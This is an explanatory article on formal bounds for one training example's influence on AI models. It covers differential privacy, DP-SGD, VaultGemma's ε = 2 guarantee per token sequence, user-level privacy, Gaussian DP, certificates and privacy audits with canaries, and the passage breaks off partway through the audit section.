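# Formal guarantees that no single training example dominates an AI model's behavior

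## What it means to bound the influence of one training example

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from training data such as web pages, books, code, conversations and images. A large language model may learn from trillions of words, and its developer may claim that no single item among them has much effect on what the model does. A formal guarantee of limited influence states that claim mathematically, so that others can check it. People want such guarantees for different reasons. A patient whose record is in the training data wants assurance that the model cannot reveal it. A developer who collected text from the open web wants to know that one planted page cannot change the model's answers. A court may need to decide whether a particular work contributed to a particular output.

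Differential privacy (DP) limits each example's influence in advance, through the way the developer trains the model. Certified defenses prove that no change to a small number of training examples could have altered a particular prediction. Data attribution estimates how much individual examples contributed to a model's behavior, without bounding the estimate's error. All three are based on comparing a model trained with an example to one trained without it.

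### Influence as a difference between two trainings

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training starts with random parameters and repeats one step many times. In each step, the training program draws a batch of examples and computes each example's gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on that example. The program then shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average error. Pretraining does this on a broad collection of text, and fine-tuning continues on a smaller, more specific one.

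Because the starting parameters and the batches are random, two runs on identical data produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat training as drawing a sample from a probability distribution over models, where the dataset determines the distribution. Write A for the training procedure, D for the dataset and A(D) for the random model that results. To compare models one also needs a measurement m, for instance the probability that a model responds to a certain prompt with a certain sentence. *MAGIC* (2025) breaks the pipeline into the same pieces: choose the data, train, evaluate. The influence of an example z on the measured behavior is then

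influence of z = average of m(A(D)) − average of m(A(D without z)),

with both averages running over the randomness of training.

Estimating the averages takes a lot of compute. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found that the noise in a single pair of runs hides the effect of one document. For each of three text collections, they instead trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. Every model saw a random quarter of about two million documents, so they could compare the models that had seen a given document with those that had not. Their rankings of documents began to stabilize only at around a hundred models. *TRAP* (2026) uses less compute by training just two models on complementary halves of the data, and acknowledges that a single pair is noisy.

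Zhang and colleagues measured how much individual training documents influenced models' predictions on news articles the models had never seen. A typical article received almost no influence from any single training document, but a few had one dominant source. In the most extreme pair they list, a training article raised the models' accuracy at predicting the tokens of a near-identical unseen article by 38 percentage points. A loose claim of small influence can therefore be true of typical documents and still mislead, whereas a guarantee has to hold for the exceptions as well.

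The average effect of removing a training example can also understate its influence. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but greatly increased the spread of predictions across training runs. They propose measuring influence as a distance between the distributions of outcomes with and without the example. DP also constrains the whole distribution, since it limits the change in the probability of every outcome.

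### Memorization and extraction

If the measured behavior is the model's accuracy on the example itself, influence is how much better the model predicts a text because it trained on it. Zhang and colleagues call this counterfactual memorization. More commonly, memorization means that a model retains a specific text, and researchers test for it by extraction. They prompt the model with the opening of a training document and compare the continuation with the original. A typical test uses 50 tokens as the prompt and compares the model's output with the next 50. A full match counts as exact memorization, and a match within a 10% edit distance counts as approximate memorization.

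Extraction and influence measure different things. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) distinguish completion, where a model produces the rest of a text, from extraction, which also requires that the text was in the training data. They pretrained language models, collected 50-token sequences that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some of these had near-duplicates left in the data, some remained as shorter overlapping fragments, and others were patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

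A text with hundreds of copies may be easy to extract even though each copy has almost no influence, because the model would have learned the same words from the other copies. Zhang and colleagues found that among roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, measured memorization fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Conversely, a document might change which product a model recommends even if none of its sentences can be extracted. Failed extraction therefore does not show that influence is small, and a bound on the influence of each copy does not rule out extraction.

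### One document, three kinds of claim

Suppose one document in a training set mentions where an obscure inventor died. Across many training runs, a model asked for the place answers correctly with probability 0.30 if the document is in the training data and 0.02, by a lucky guess, if it is not. The document's influence on this behavior is the difference, 0.28.

Take differential privacy first. In the standard definition, which McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, apply to text, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-DP if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set O of possible outcomes,

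Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The inequality holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. Smaller ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee, and δ is usually tiny. At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so an outcome with probability 0.02 without the document can have a probability of at most about 0.15 with it. The observed 0.30 is impossible under this guarantee because it requires an ε of at least ln(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7. An outsider can use the same reasoning to refute a developer's claim. The outcomes in the definition are trained models, but the bound also applies to anything computed from the model afterwards, including its response to a prompt nobody had thought of during training. DP researchers call this property post-processing.

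The guarantee limits the ratio between a behavior's probabilities with and without the example, so the absolute change it allows depends on the starting probability. If a model trained without the example would guess a given phone number once in a million attempts, ε = 2 keeps the chance below eight in a million, whatever the example contained. But if a behavior is already fairly likely, a single example could raise its probability from 0.12 to 0.88 without violating the inequality in either direction. Real effects are usually far smaller than this worst case. Still, ε = 2 is much better evidence that a model will not reveal a secret than that no single example can change a close decision.

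A certificate guarantees that no change to at most k training examples could alter the model's answer to one prompt. If all the random choices in training are fixed, each dataset yields exactly one model and one answer. Since the two probabilities in the inventor example differ by 0.28, the answers with and without the document must differ for at least 28% of those random choices, and in those cases no valid certificate exists, even for k = 1. In the other cases a certificate might exist, but it would also have to cover every other document that an attacker could have removed, altered or inserted. Failure to find a certificate is weak evidence that an answer is unstable, because the proof methods are conservative and miss many stable answers.

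Data attribution would estimate the 0.28. Retraining a large model hundreds of times is infeasible, so most methods approximate the result from an existing model. The estimate might be 0.25, or 0.05 if the approximation suits the model badly. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) collects earlier evidence that influence functions, the classical approximation, can track something other than the result of retraining. Even an accurate estimate would apply only to this document and this question, and would set no limit on the effect another document could have.

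The claims therefore differ in scope as well as strength. A DP guarantee covers all datasets, units and outcomes, but allows some change in the probability of each outcome. A certificate guarantees that one answer stays the same for all datasets within k examples of the real one. Of these, only attribution identifies which documents mattered.

### What counts as one example

The meaning of a DP guarantee depends largely on what counts as a unit in the phrase "differ in one unit". For example, VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with DP and released in September 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

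The developers first sampled documents from many source collections, drawing more heavily on some than on others. A single document could enter the mixture up to seven times, although for most collections the number was below three. The developers then packed the documents into sequences of equal length, so short documents share a sequence and long ones span several. The guarantee treats each of these sequences as a separate unit, even when two are identical because a document was drawn twice.

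A short note that entered the mixture once and landed inside one sequence has the full protection of ε = 2. An essay of 5,000 tokens fills about five sequences, or about 35 if the sampler drew it seven times. Group privacy extends the guarantee to several sequences together. By its basic rule, ε for k sequences is k times ε for one, and δ grows too. For two sequences ε is already 4, and an outcome with probability 0.02 could then rise to 0.98. For 35 sequences ε is 70, which excludes nothing of practical interest.

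These are limits on what the guarantee establishes. Actual influence may be well below them, because the noise in DP training still obscures a text that appears a few times. The noise does not obscure everything, however. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi got VaultGemma to produce exact completions for 7.6% of a set of sequences chosen because they recur in a public text collection.

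In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that under this guarantee, if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", while a fact found in many sequences is generally available to it. This is a fair reading for names, numbers and other details that a model would hardly ever guess. It is too generous for facts that a model could half guess anyway, because one sequence could still raise the chance that the model states them by a factor of up to 7.4.

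Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey of DP methods for synthetic data, that a common packing method can split one example into two, so a guarantee stated for the original example no longer holds without a correction. They recommend turning packing off when using standard DP fine-tuning software. VaultGemma's developers avoided this error by defining the unit as the sequence produced by packing. Their guarantee is valid as stated, but it covers a packed sequence that no author or reader would recognize as one piece of text.

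### Documents, users and sources

Suppose a blogger writes a 5,000-token essay that mentions a named colleague's illness throughout, then mentions it again in two short posts. A second author on the same website republishes the essay. If no text is sampled more than once and the texts are cut into as few sequences as possible, the illness appears in twelve sequences, four documents, the writing of two users and one source. The table applies the basic group-privacy rule to each type of unit, assuming a guarantee of ε = 2 for one unit of that type.

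| Privacy unit | Units that contain the fact | ε for all of them together | Highest probability allowed for an outcome that has probability 0.02 without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of 1,024 tokens | 12 | 24 | above 0.99 |
| Document | 4 | 8 | above 0.99 |
| User (author) | 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Source (website) | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |

The same ε therefore gives different guarantees for different units. It is also harder to achieve with larger units, because there are fewer of them and each can change the model more. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a large language model with DP takes at least tens of thousands of units, which is feasible when the units are a technology company's users but almost impossible when they are hospitals.

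They still think example-level guarantees have limited meaning in most real applications, and they prefer to protect users or larger groups. Under their rule of thumb, a guarantee is strong if ε is at most 1 and reasonable if ε is at most 10. This assumes that the protected unit is a user, or that each user contributes at most one example, so the rule doesn't apply to VaultGemma's ε of 2.0. Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level protection is better where data maps clearly to users, but a mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles does not. Even where accounts exist, they don't correspond exactly to people. By the same group-privacy rule, a person with two accounts, each protected at ε = 1, is protected at ε = 2.

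The ill colleague in the blogging example wrote none of the text, so a guarantee that treats users as authors does not cover the colleague's interest in it. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) study this problem with email in *It's My Data Too*. If each message belongs only to its sender, removing everything Bob sent does not remove Alice's message hoping that he is recovering well from surgery. They therefore attribute each message to its sender and all its recipients, and define a guarantee that the trained model would be nearly the same even if every message Bob ever sent or received had contained different text. To achieve this, they select a subset of the messages in which no person appears more than a fixed number of times. Finding the largest such subset is computationally hard.

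Their definition depends on records of who took part in each message, so it cannot protect Bob when other people discuss him in a conversation he had no part in. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) adds that a whole community may share a secret, in which case withholding any one member's data does not keep it from the model. No way of dividing a dataset into units reliably puts all the text that reveals a secret into one unit. The choice of unit determines whose absence the guarantee simulates, and a reader has to judge separately whether that absence would have been enough to protect the secret.

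### Changes, behaviors and stages

The definition must also specify how two neighboring datasets differ. One dataset may lack a unit that the other has, contain a blank in its place (the convention behind VaultGemma's figures), or contain a different unit. Ponomareva and colleagues treat the first two as comparable and count protection against replacement as about twice as strong at the same ε, because a replacement is a removal plus an addition. For poisoning, where an attacker chooses what to insert and how often, the number of units that may change matters at least as much. A DP guarantee weakens rapidly as that number grows, while a certificate holds in full up to its certified radius, the largest number of changed examples that the proof covers, and guarantees nothing beyond it.

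A certificate or attribution claim must specify which model behavior it covers, but a DP guarantee need not. A proof that a spam filter's verdict on one message is stable does not cover its verdict on another message. Similarly, a training example's attribution score for a model's error on a text may differ from its score for whether the model outputs a particular name from that text.

The guarantee also depends on which stages of training use DP. A developer who applies DP only during fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data uncovered. Smaller steps can also fall outside the guarantee. For example, VaultGemma uses a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, that Google built without DP. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* identifies a harder case, in which a model's behavior affects the data it later trains on, as when people rate its outputs and the ratings become training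 data. Removing one early example may then change everything that follows, and a comparison that holds the later data fixed would miss part of that example's influence.

### What a complete claim states

*Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024), a study of machine translation, contains a useful model of disclosure. It names the trusted party (a service provider who runs the training correctly), limits the guarantee to a single training run, identifies the public pretraining data, and distinguishes a sentence from a whole conversation as the unit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) adds the search for good training settings, which uses the data as well. Extended to certificates and attribution, a complete claim gives:

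1. The kind of claim and its strength: ε and δ, the certified radius, or the tested accuracy of an attribution estimate.
2. The privacy unit, or what a certificate or estimate counts as one example, and whether the developer fixed it before or after sampling, splitting and packing.
3. The largest number of units that one document, user or source can occupy, counting repeats.
4. The permitted change: removal, blanking, replacement or insertion.
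5. The behavior covered: every output of the model, or a list of predictions or measurements.
6. The stages and data covered, including pretraining, fine-tuning, the tokenizer and the choice of training settings.
7. The parties that a reader has to trust, and the evidence that the training run followed the procedure in the proof.

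## Training a model with differential privacy

The (ε, δ) inequality limits how much one privacy unit can change the probability of any set of possible outcomes. One way to read it is as a limit on guessing. Suppose an attacker wants to find out whether a certain text was in a model's training data. The attacker already has every other training text, knows exactly how the developer trained the model, and can read all its parameters. The attacker runs some test on the model and concludes either "member" or "not a member". Let O be the set of models for which the test concludes "member". If the text was in the data, the probability of O is the test's true-positive rate, the share of members it catches. If the text was absent, the probability of O is the false-positive rate. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, accordingly write the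 guarantee as

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

At ε = 2, with δ small enough to ignore, a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate can correctly identify at most about 7.4% of training-set members. This limit applies to every such test, because the inequality holds for every set O of outputs.

The guarantee also limits how far the model can change the attacker's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the odds that the text was in the training data by at most e^ε. At ε = 2, that factor is about 7.4, so a 50% belief can rise to at most about 88%, and a 1% belief to about 7%. These are upper limits for an attacker who knows nearly everything, and most real attackers know far less.

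The term δ allows for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advises keeping δ below one divided by the number of examples, because a larger δ can allow a program to publish some examples in full. For instance, a program that published each training text with probability δ and did nothing else would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million texts and a δ of one in a thousand, it would publish about a thousand of them.

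### One step of DP-SGD

The simplest idea would be to train normally and then add noise to the finished parameters. Abadi and colleagues rejected this because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. They limited each example's effect at every step of training instead. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training loop. Each step runs as follows:

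1. Sample a batch. Include each of the N examples with a small probability q, independently of the others. The expected batch size is B = qN.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add noise. To every entry of the sum, add an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
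6. Divide by B and pass the result to the optimizer, the rule that updates the parameters.

Developers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but there they can clip the batch average. An example whose gradient is a thousand times longer than the others could still determine the direction of that average. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient before summing, so adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most the clipping threshold C, even if an attacker wrote that example to produce a huge gradient.

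Clipping affects ordinary examples as well as outliers. In their scaling experiments, McKenna and colleagues used a limit low enough to shorten most gradients.

The division in the last step must use the expected batch size, as Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable DP-SGD*. The actual size depends on whether the program drew a given example, so dividing by it would let that example rescale all the others' contributions.

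Clipping alone does not hide whether an example was used, because the sum of gradients with the example still differs from the sum without it. Training therefore also adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where C is the clipping limit. An attacker who knew all the other gradients could subtract them, leaving either noise alone or noise plus the example's gradient, clipped to length C. Only noise along that gradient's direction helps conceal it, so the attacker needs to consider only the component of the remainder in that direction. This component follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, centered at C if the example was used and at 0 if it was not. A larger σ makes these two distributions overlap more. Halving C halves both the example's contribution and the noise, so for a single step on a known batch, privacy depends only on σ.

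The optimizer receives only the noisy result, so nothing it does can reveal more about the example than that result does. Developers can therefore use whichever optimizer works best. McKenna and colleagues used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter and is a common choice for language models.

### Random batches and the accountant

Random sampling also makes the attacker's task harder, because any given example is absent from most batches. An attacker who sees a suspicious noisy gradient cannot tell whether the batch contained the example or the noise was unusual. By Abadi and colleagues' rule of thumb, if a step is (ε, δ)-DP for the examples in its batch, with ε at most 1, sampling makes it roughly (qε, qδ)-DP for the whole dataset, where q is the probability that an example is sampled.

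The privacy guarantee depends on how the program draws the batches. Most training software shuffles the data and works through it in order, so each example appears exactly once per pass. Developers have often trained this way while reporting the ε that holds for independent sampling. Chua and colleagues proved that shuffling can give a considerably weaker guarantee than independent sampling at the same noise level.

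They also removed the main practical obstacle to independent sampling, which is that it produces batches of varying size while the hardware needs a fixed size. Their program fills small batches with dummy examples of zero weight and drops examples from batches that are too large, and the proof adds a small amount to δ to account for the dropped examples. On a dataset of about 46 million online advertising records, private models trained this way performed about as well as models trained with shuffling and the same noise. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma's developers started with uniform batches and then switched to this method.

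Each step reveals a little about an example, and a program called an accountant adds up the total. It measures the privacy loss of an outcome, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability with the example and without it. The losses of successive steps add. Adding each step's worst-case ε greatly overstates the total, because the noise would have to favor the attacker at every step. In practice, the noise makes the example look present at some steps and absent at others, and much of this cancels. For small losses, the total therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

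Abadi and colleagues' accountant tracks the moments of the privacy loss, which summarize its whole distribution. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives an ε of about 1.26, compared with about 9.34 from the best earlier theorem. The algorithm and the noise are the same in both cases, so the smaller ε comes entirely from a better proof. Newer accountants, including the one used for VaultGemma, compute the distribution of the privacy loss numerically. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) treat these accountants' results as exact up to rounding, because attackers who are allowed to choose the entire training dataset come close to the computed limits.

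These calculations assume that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step, although a developer normally releases only the final model. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Annamalai showing that, for DP-SGD with independent sampling, releasing only the final model does not in general justify a smaller ε. Proving a smaller ε would require further assumptions, such as one about the shape of the error function that training minimizes. On a particular real dataset, the final model may still leak much less than the worst case.

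### VaultGemma's training run

*VaultGemma* reports a training run of 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. With these settings, the accountant gives ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence. The technical report does not state the number of training sequences, but dividing the 13 trillion training tokens by the sequence length of 1,024 gives an estimate. The other quantities in the table follow from that estimate and the published settings.

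| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences in the dataset | 13 trillion ÷ 1,024 | about 12.7 billion |
| Chance that a given step uses a given sequence | 517,989 ÷ 12.7 billion | about 1 in 24,500 |
| Expected uses of one sequence in the whole run | 100,000 ÷ 24,500 | about 4.1 |
| Largest contribution of one sequence to the averaged gradient | C ÷ 517,989 | about 1.9 millionths of C |
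| Standard deviation of the noise in that direction | 0.614 × C ÷ 517,989 | about 1.2 millionths of C |

The last two rows show that the noise alone gives modest protection. In a step that uses the sequence, the sequence's contribution can be 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who knew which four steps used the sequence could combine the evidence from them into a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations. A test with a 1% false-positive rate could then detect about 82% of sequences used in training in the worst case, where every gradient reaches the clipping limit in a direction the attacker can predict. A formula from Chua and colleagues for training without random sampling gives an ε of about 25 for four such uses.

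Random sampling lowers ε to 2, because the attacker has to find about four faint signals at unknown steps among 100,000. So the batches must stay secret as well as the noise. If the developers published a log of which sequences went into each batch, the guarantee of ε = 2 would no longer hold against anyone who read it.

Sequences are used four times on average, but the number varies. If they are drawn independently, about 1.7% of them, or more than 200 million, would never enter a batch, while nearly 1% would appear ten times or more. The average also depends on the estimated number of sequences. Developers often set δ close to one divided by the number of units, which here are sequences. If VaultGemma's developers did so, there were about 9 billion sequences, and each was used between five and six times on average.

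Training ran on 2,048 chips, each of which processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so the hardware could handle 524,288 sequences per step. That is about 6,300 more than the expected batch size. The actual batch size varies randomly with a standard deviation of only about 720, so batches too large for the hardware would be extremely rare. Under Chua and colleagues' theorem, the allowance for them is about 1% of the published δ.

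The batch is so large because a larger batch reduces the noise in the average gradient. DP-SGD adds noise once per step, however many sequences are in the batch, so at a fixed noise multiplier, doubling the batch halves the noise in the average. A pattern that many sequences share isn't reduced in this way, because it adds up across the batch. McKenna and colleagues call the noise multiplier divided by the batch size the noise-batch ratio, and find it a better predictor of how well a model learns than the multiplier alone. For VaultGemma the ratio is about 1.2 millionths. The noise in each parameter is therefore tiny, but over a billion parameters it adds up to a vector about 4% as long as the clipping limit. The averaged gradient can't be longer than that limit and is usually much shorter, because the gradients of different sequences point in different directions and partly cancel.

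### Gaussian differential privacy

A published pair of ε and δ gives readers less information than the developer has, because the same training run satisfies a whole curve of such pairs, with a larger ε for each smaller δ. This matters even for VaultGemma, whose δ alone would permit a procedure that published one or two of its 12.7 billion training sequences outright in a typical run. DP-SGD does not do this, because with Gaussian noise larger privacy losses become steadily rarer. But readers can learn this only from the algorithm, since the same pair would be equally valid for a procedure that did publish sequences.

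Gomez and colleagues therefore propose reporting Gaussian differential privacy (GDP), which has one parameter, μ. A procedure is μ-GDP if detecting an example from the trained model is at least as hard as the following task: given one random number, decide whether it came from a bell curve centered at 0 or from one centered at μ, both with standard deviation 1. A single DP-SGD step on a known batch fits this description exactly, with μ = 1/σ. The definition gives a limit for every possible false-positive rate at once:

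true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

Reporting only a single (ε, δ) pair can make a guarantee look much weaker than it is. In one example, an image classifier is trained with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Judging from that pair alone, a test with a 10% false-positive rate might catch more than 99.9% of the training set's members, so the guarantee looks worthless. The full curve shows that no test can catch more than 61% at that false-positive rate, and μ = 1.57 reproduces the curve almost perfectly.

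The next table makes the same comparison at a 1% false-positive rate. The ε values come from Kulynych and Honkela, and the limits in the third column come from Gomez and colleagues. The last column follows from the inequality at the start of this section and its counterpart for non-members.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Most members a test can catch, given μ | Most members a test can catch, given only ε and δ |
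|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 81% |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | over 99% |

The choice of measure hardly matters at small ε, but at the values common in machine learning, ε alone can make a useful guarantee look meaningless. It can also rank guarantees in the wrong order when their δ values differ. For Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is a stronger guarantee than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, because its μ is lower (1.26 against 1.31).

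Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) does not suit every training run. Gomez and colleagues find that it describes DP-SGD well if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. In that range, a guarantee stated as μ overstates the attacker's greatest possible advantage (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) by at most two percentage points. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is far outside that range.

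An older conversion formula would greatly understate VaultGemma's ε. The formula is μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), where T is the number of steps, and it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps. With VaultGemma's settings it gives μ ≈ 0.047, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.26 at the published δ, whereas the accountant gives 2.0. The formula treats the total privacy loss as the sum of many small contributions. But with so little noise per step, most of the risk at such a small δ comes from the very rare case where one of the few steps that use the sequence also draws noise that exposes it.

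Gomez and colleagues avoid this error by computing the exact curve, then choosing the smallest μ that is safe everywhere on it. Where the fit is poor, they recommend publishing the curve itself. Outsiders can't convert the published figures to μ, because a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not imply any finite μ.

Existing policies set limits in terms of ε, so Kulynych and Honkela looked for the μ that carries the same worst-case risk as a given ε with δ = 0. The answer depends on which risk one measures. For ε = 2, μ is 0.88 if one measures the advantage of a test with a 1% false-positive rate, but 0.47 if the rate is one in 100,000. They recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and ε/3 where rare events don't matter. Under the general rule, a policy limit of ε = 1 would become μ = 0.2. The rule is for converting policy limits, and it would be a mistake to use it to calculate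 the μ of an already trained model.

### Protecting users instead of examples

Clipping each example separately does not limit the total effect of a person who contributes many examples. For example, *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used emails from the energy company Enron in which the median sender had written two of the training records and the most prolific had written 5,049.

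*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to adapt DP-SGD. With example sampling, the developer discards data until no user has more than k examples, then runs DP-SGD as before with enough extra noise to hide all k together. The amount of extra noise required depends on how the privacy guarantee is proved. General-purpose rules for groups of examples make ε grow exponentially with k in some settings. Charles and colleagues instead calculated how many of a user's k examples are likely to land in the same batch, and obtained an exact accountant under which ε grows almost in proportion to k.

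User sampling changes the algorithm. At each step, the program draws a random set of users, takes up to k examples from each, and averages the gradients of each user's examples. It then clips each average to length C, sums over users and adds noise. The accountant works as before but counts users instead of examples. A sender with 5,049 emails and a sender with one now have the same maximum effect on a step. If a user's examples are varied, their gradients partly cancel when averaged before clipping. The average is then shorter, so the developer can choose a smaller C and add less noise.

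Either way, the developer must choose k. A high value requires more noise in example sampling and more computation per user in user sampling, while a low value wastes data. When Chua, Huang and their coauthors tried three values while fine-tuning a small language model on the Enron emails with example sampling, five emails per sender worked best at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8. Trying many values takes a lot of computation for large models, so *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) recommends setting k to the median number of examples per user when using example sampling.

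In tests on a model with 350 million parameters, user sampling gave better results in most settings, but published accounts differ on which ones. Charles and colleagues report that it was significantly better when the guarantee had to be strong or the computing budget was large. In a summary of the work a year later, Ganesh and Charles list strong privacy as an exception on one of the two datasets, a collection of news articles. A developer who needs a small ε therefore has reason to try both sampling methods.

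### What the proof covers

The post-processing property extends the guarantee to later computations on the model. As stated in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), the theorem requires those computations to be independent of the training data, so it covers compressing the model or training another model on its outputs, but not a search tool that looks up the original training documents while the model writes its answer.

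Ordinary fine-tuning of a differentially private model preserves the guarantee for the original training data but doesn't protect the new data. In VaultGemma's model card, Google suggests fine-tuning the model on sensitive records in fields such as healthcare and finance. If a hospital did this with ordinary training, the model's strong guarantee would still cover the web pages it was first trained on, but not the hospital's patient records.

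The proof compares two training runs that differ in only one unit, so it treats everything decided before training as fixed. That includes VaultGemma's tokenizer, which was built without differential privacy and has a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries. An unusual string, such as a prolific poster's username, could get its own entry if it appeared often enough in the tokenizer's source text, and anyone can read the vocabulary. Because entries depend on frequency, one document is unlikely to determine whether a string gets an entry, but there is no proven limit on the probability.

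Filtering the data can cause a similar gap if the filter compares documents. A filter that removes near-duplicates, for example, can keep or discard one document because of another. Filtering each document independently does not cause this gap, because removing one document does not affect whether the others are kept. VaultGemma's guarantee starts from the finished sequences, so it does not cover a document's effect on the selection of other documents.

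The choice of training settings can also depend on the data. Charles and colleagues describe tuning the clipping limit on the dataset as common but non-private. VaultGemma's developers chose their configuration using many smaller runs, including seven with different learning rates for each combination of model size and noise-batch ratio. The published ε is calculated from the settings of the final run, so if the trial runs used the same data, it would not include any effect a sequence might have had on the choice of those settings. Any leak would probably be very small, because a few settings chosen from averages over huge amounts of text can carry little information about any one sequence. The omission would be harder to justify for a small medical dataset and a developer who tries hundreds of configurations.

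Finally, the guarantee holds only if the developer's program correctly implements the algorithm in the proof. Most programming errors make a model worse, which is how developers notice them. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software library behind VaultGemma, warns that errors in DP code often make the model better. If the program adds too little noise, training goes smoothly and accuracy improves, so the developer sees no reason to look for a mistake.

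## Auditing a privacy claim

A developer whose program adds too little noise may publish a false ε in good faith, and nobody can find the mistake by examining the finished parameters. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure. Its definition compares how likely each outcome is with and without one example, and a released model is just one outcome. A program that ignores its data and always outputs the same parameters satisfies the definition with ε = 0. An ordinary program trained on medical records could, by coincidence, produce the same parameters, and inspecting them would not show which program they came from.

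An outsider can test a privacy claim with an audit, which runs a version of the experiment in the definition. The auditor randomly chooses which of a set of known examples to add to the training data, tries to detect from the model which ones were added, and calculates the smallest ε that would permit that much success. The accountant's ε is an upper bound on leakage and the audit's ε is a lower bound, so the claim is false if the audit's ε exceeds the published one.

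### From guesses to a bound on ε

Auditors call the added examples canaries. For each canary, the auditor flips a coin and adds it to the training data only if the coin lands heads. After training, the auditor computes a score, such as the probability the model assigns to the canary's text, and guesses "included" if the score exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. Researchers call this kind of guessing membership inference. It yields a detection rate (the previous section's true-positive rate) and a false-positive rate. Rearranging the limit that DP sets on guessing gives

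ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-positive rate).

If the detection rate is at least 10%, the false-positive rate is at most 1%, and δ is negligible, then ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. This refutes a claim of ε = 2, which would limit the detection rate to about 7.4%. The same calculation for correct verdicts of "absent" gives a second lower bound on ε, and *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the larger of the two.

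An auditor observes only a finite number of guesses, so an audit can show only that the detection rate is at least some value and the false-positive rate is at most some value. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses about included canaries and 1,000 about absent ones, each from an independent training run, and observes a detection rate of exactly 10% and a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. At 95% confidence, the usual statistical method (Clopper–Pearson intervals) establishes only that the true detection rate is above 8.2% and the true false-positive rate is below 1.8%. These bounds prove that ε is at least 1.5, which does not refute a claimed ε of 2. With 10,000 guesses of each kind, the same observed rates prove that ε is at least 2.05, which refutes the claim. The number of trials also limits the largest ε an audit can prove. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) puts this limit at about 5.6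 for 1,000 trials, even if every guess is correct.

For Gaussian differential privacy, the corresponding bound is

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate).

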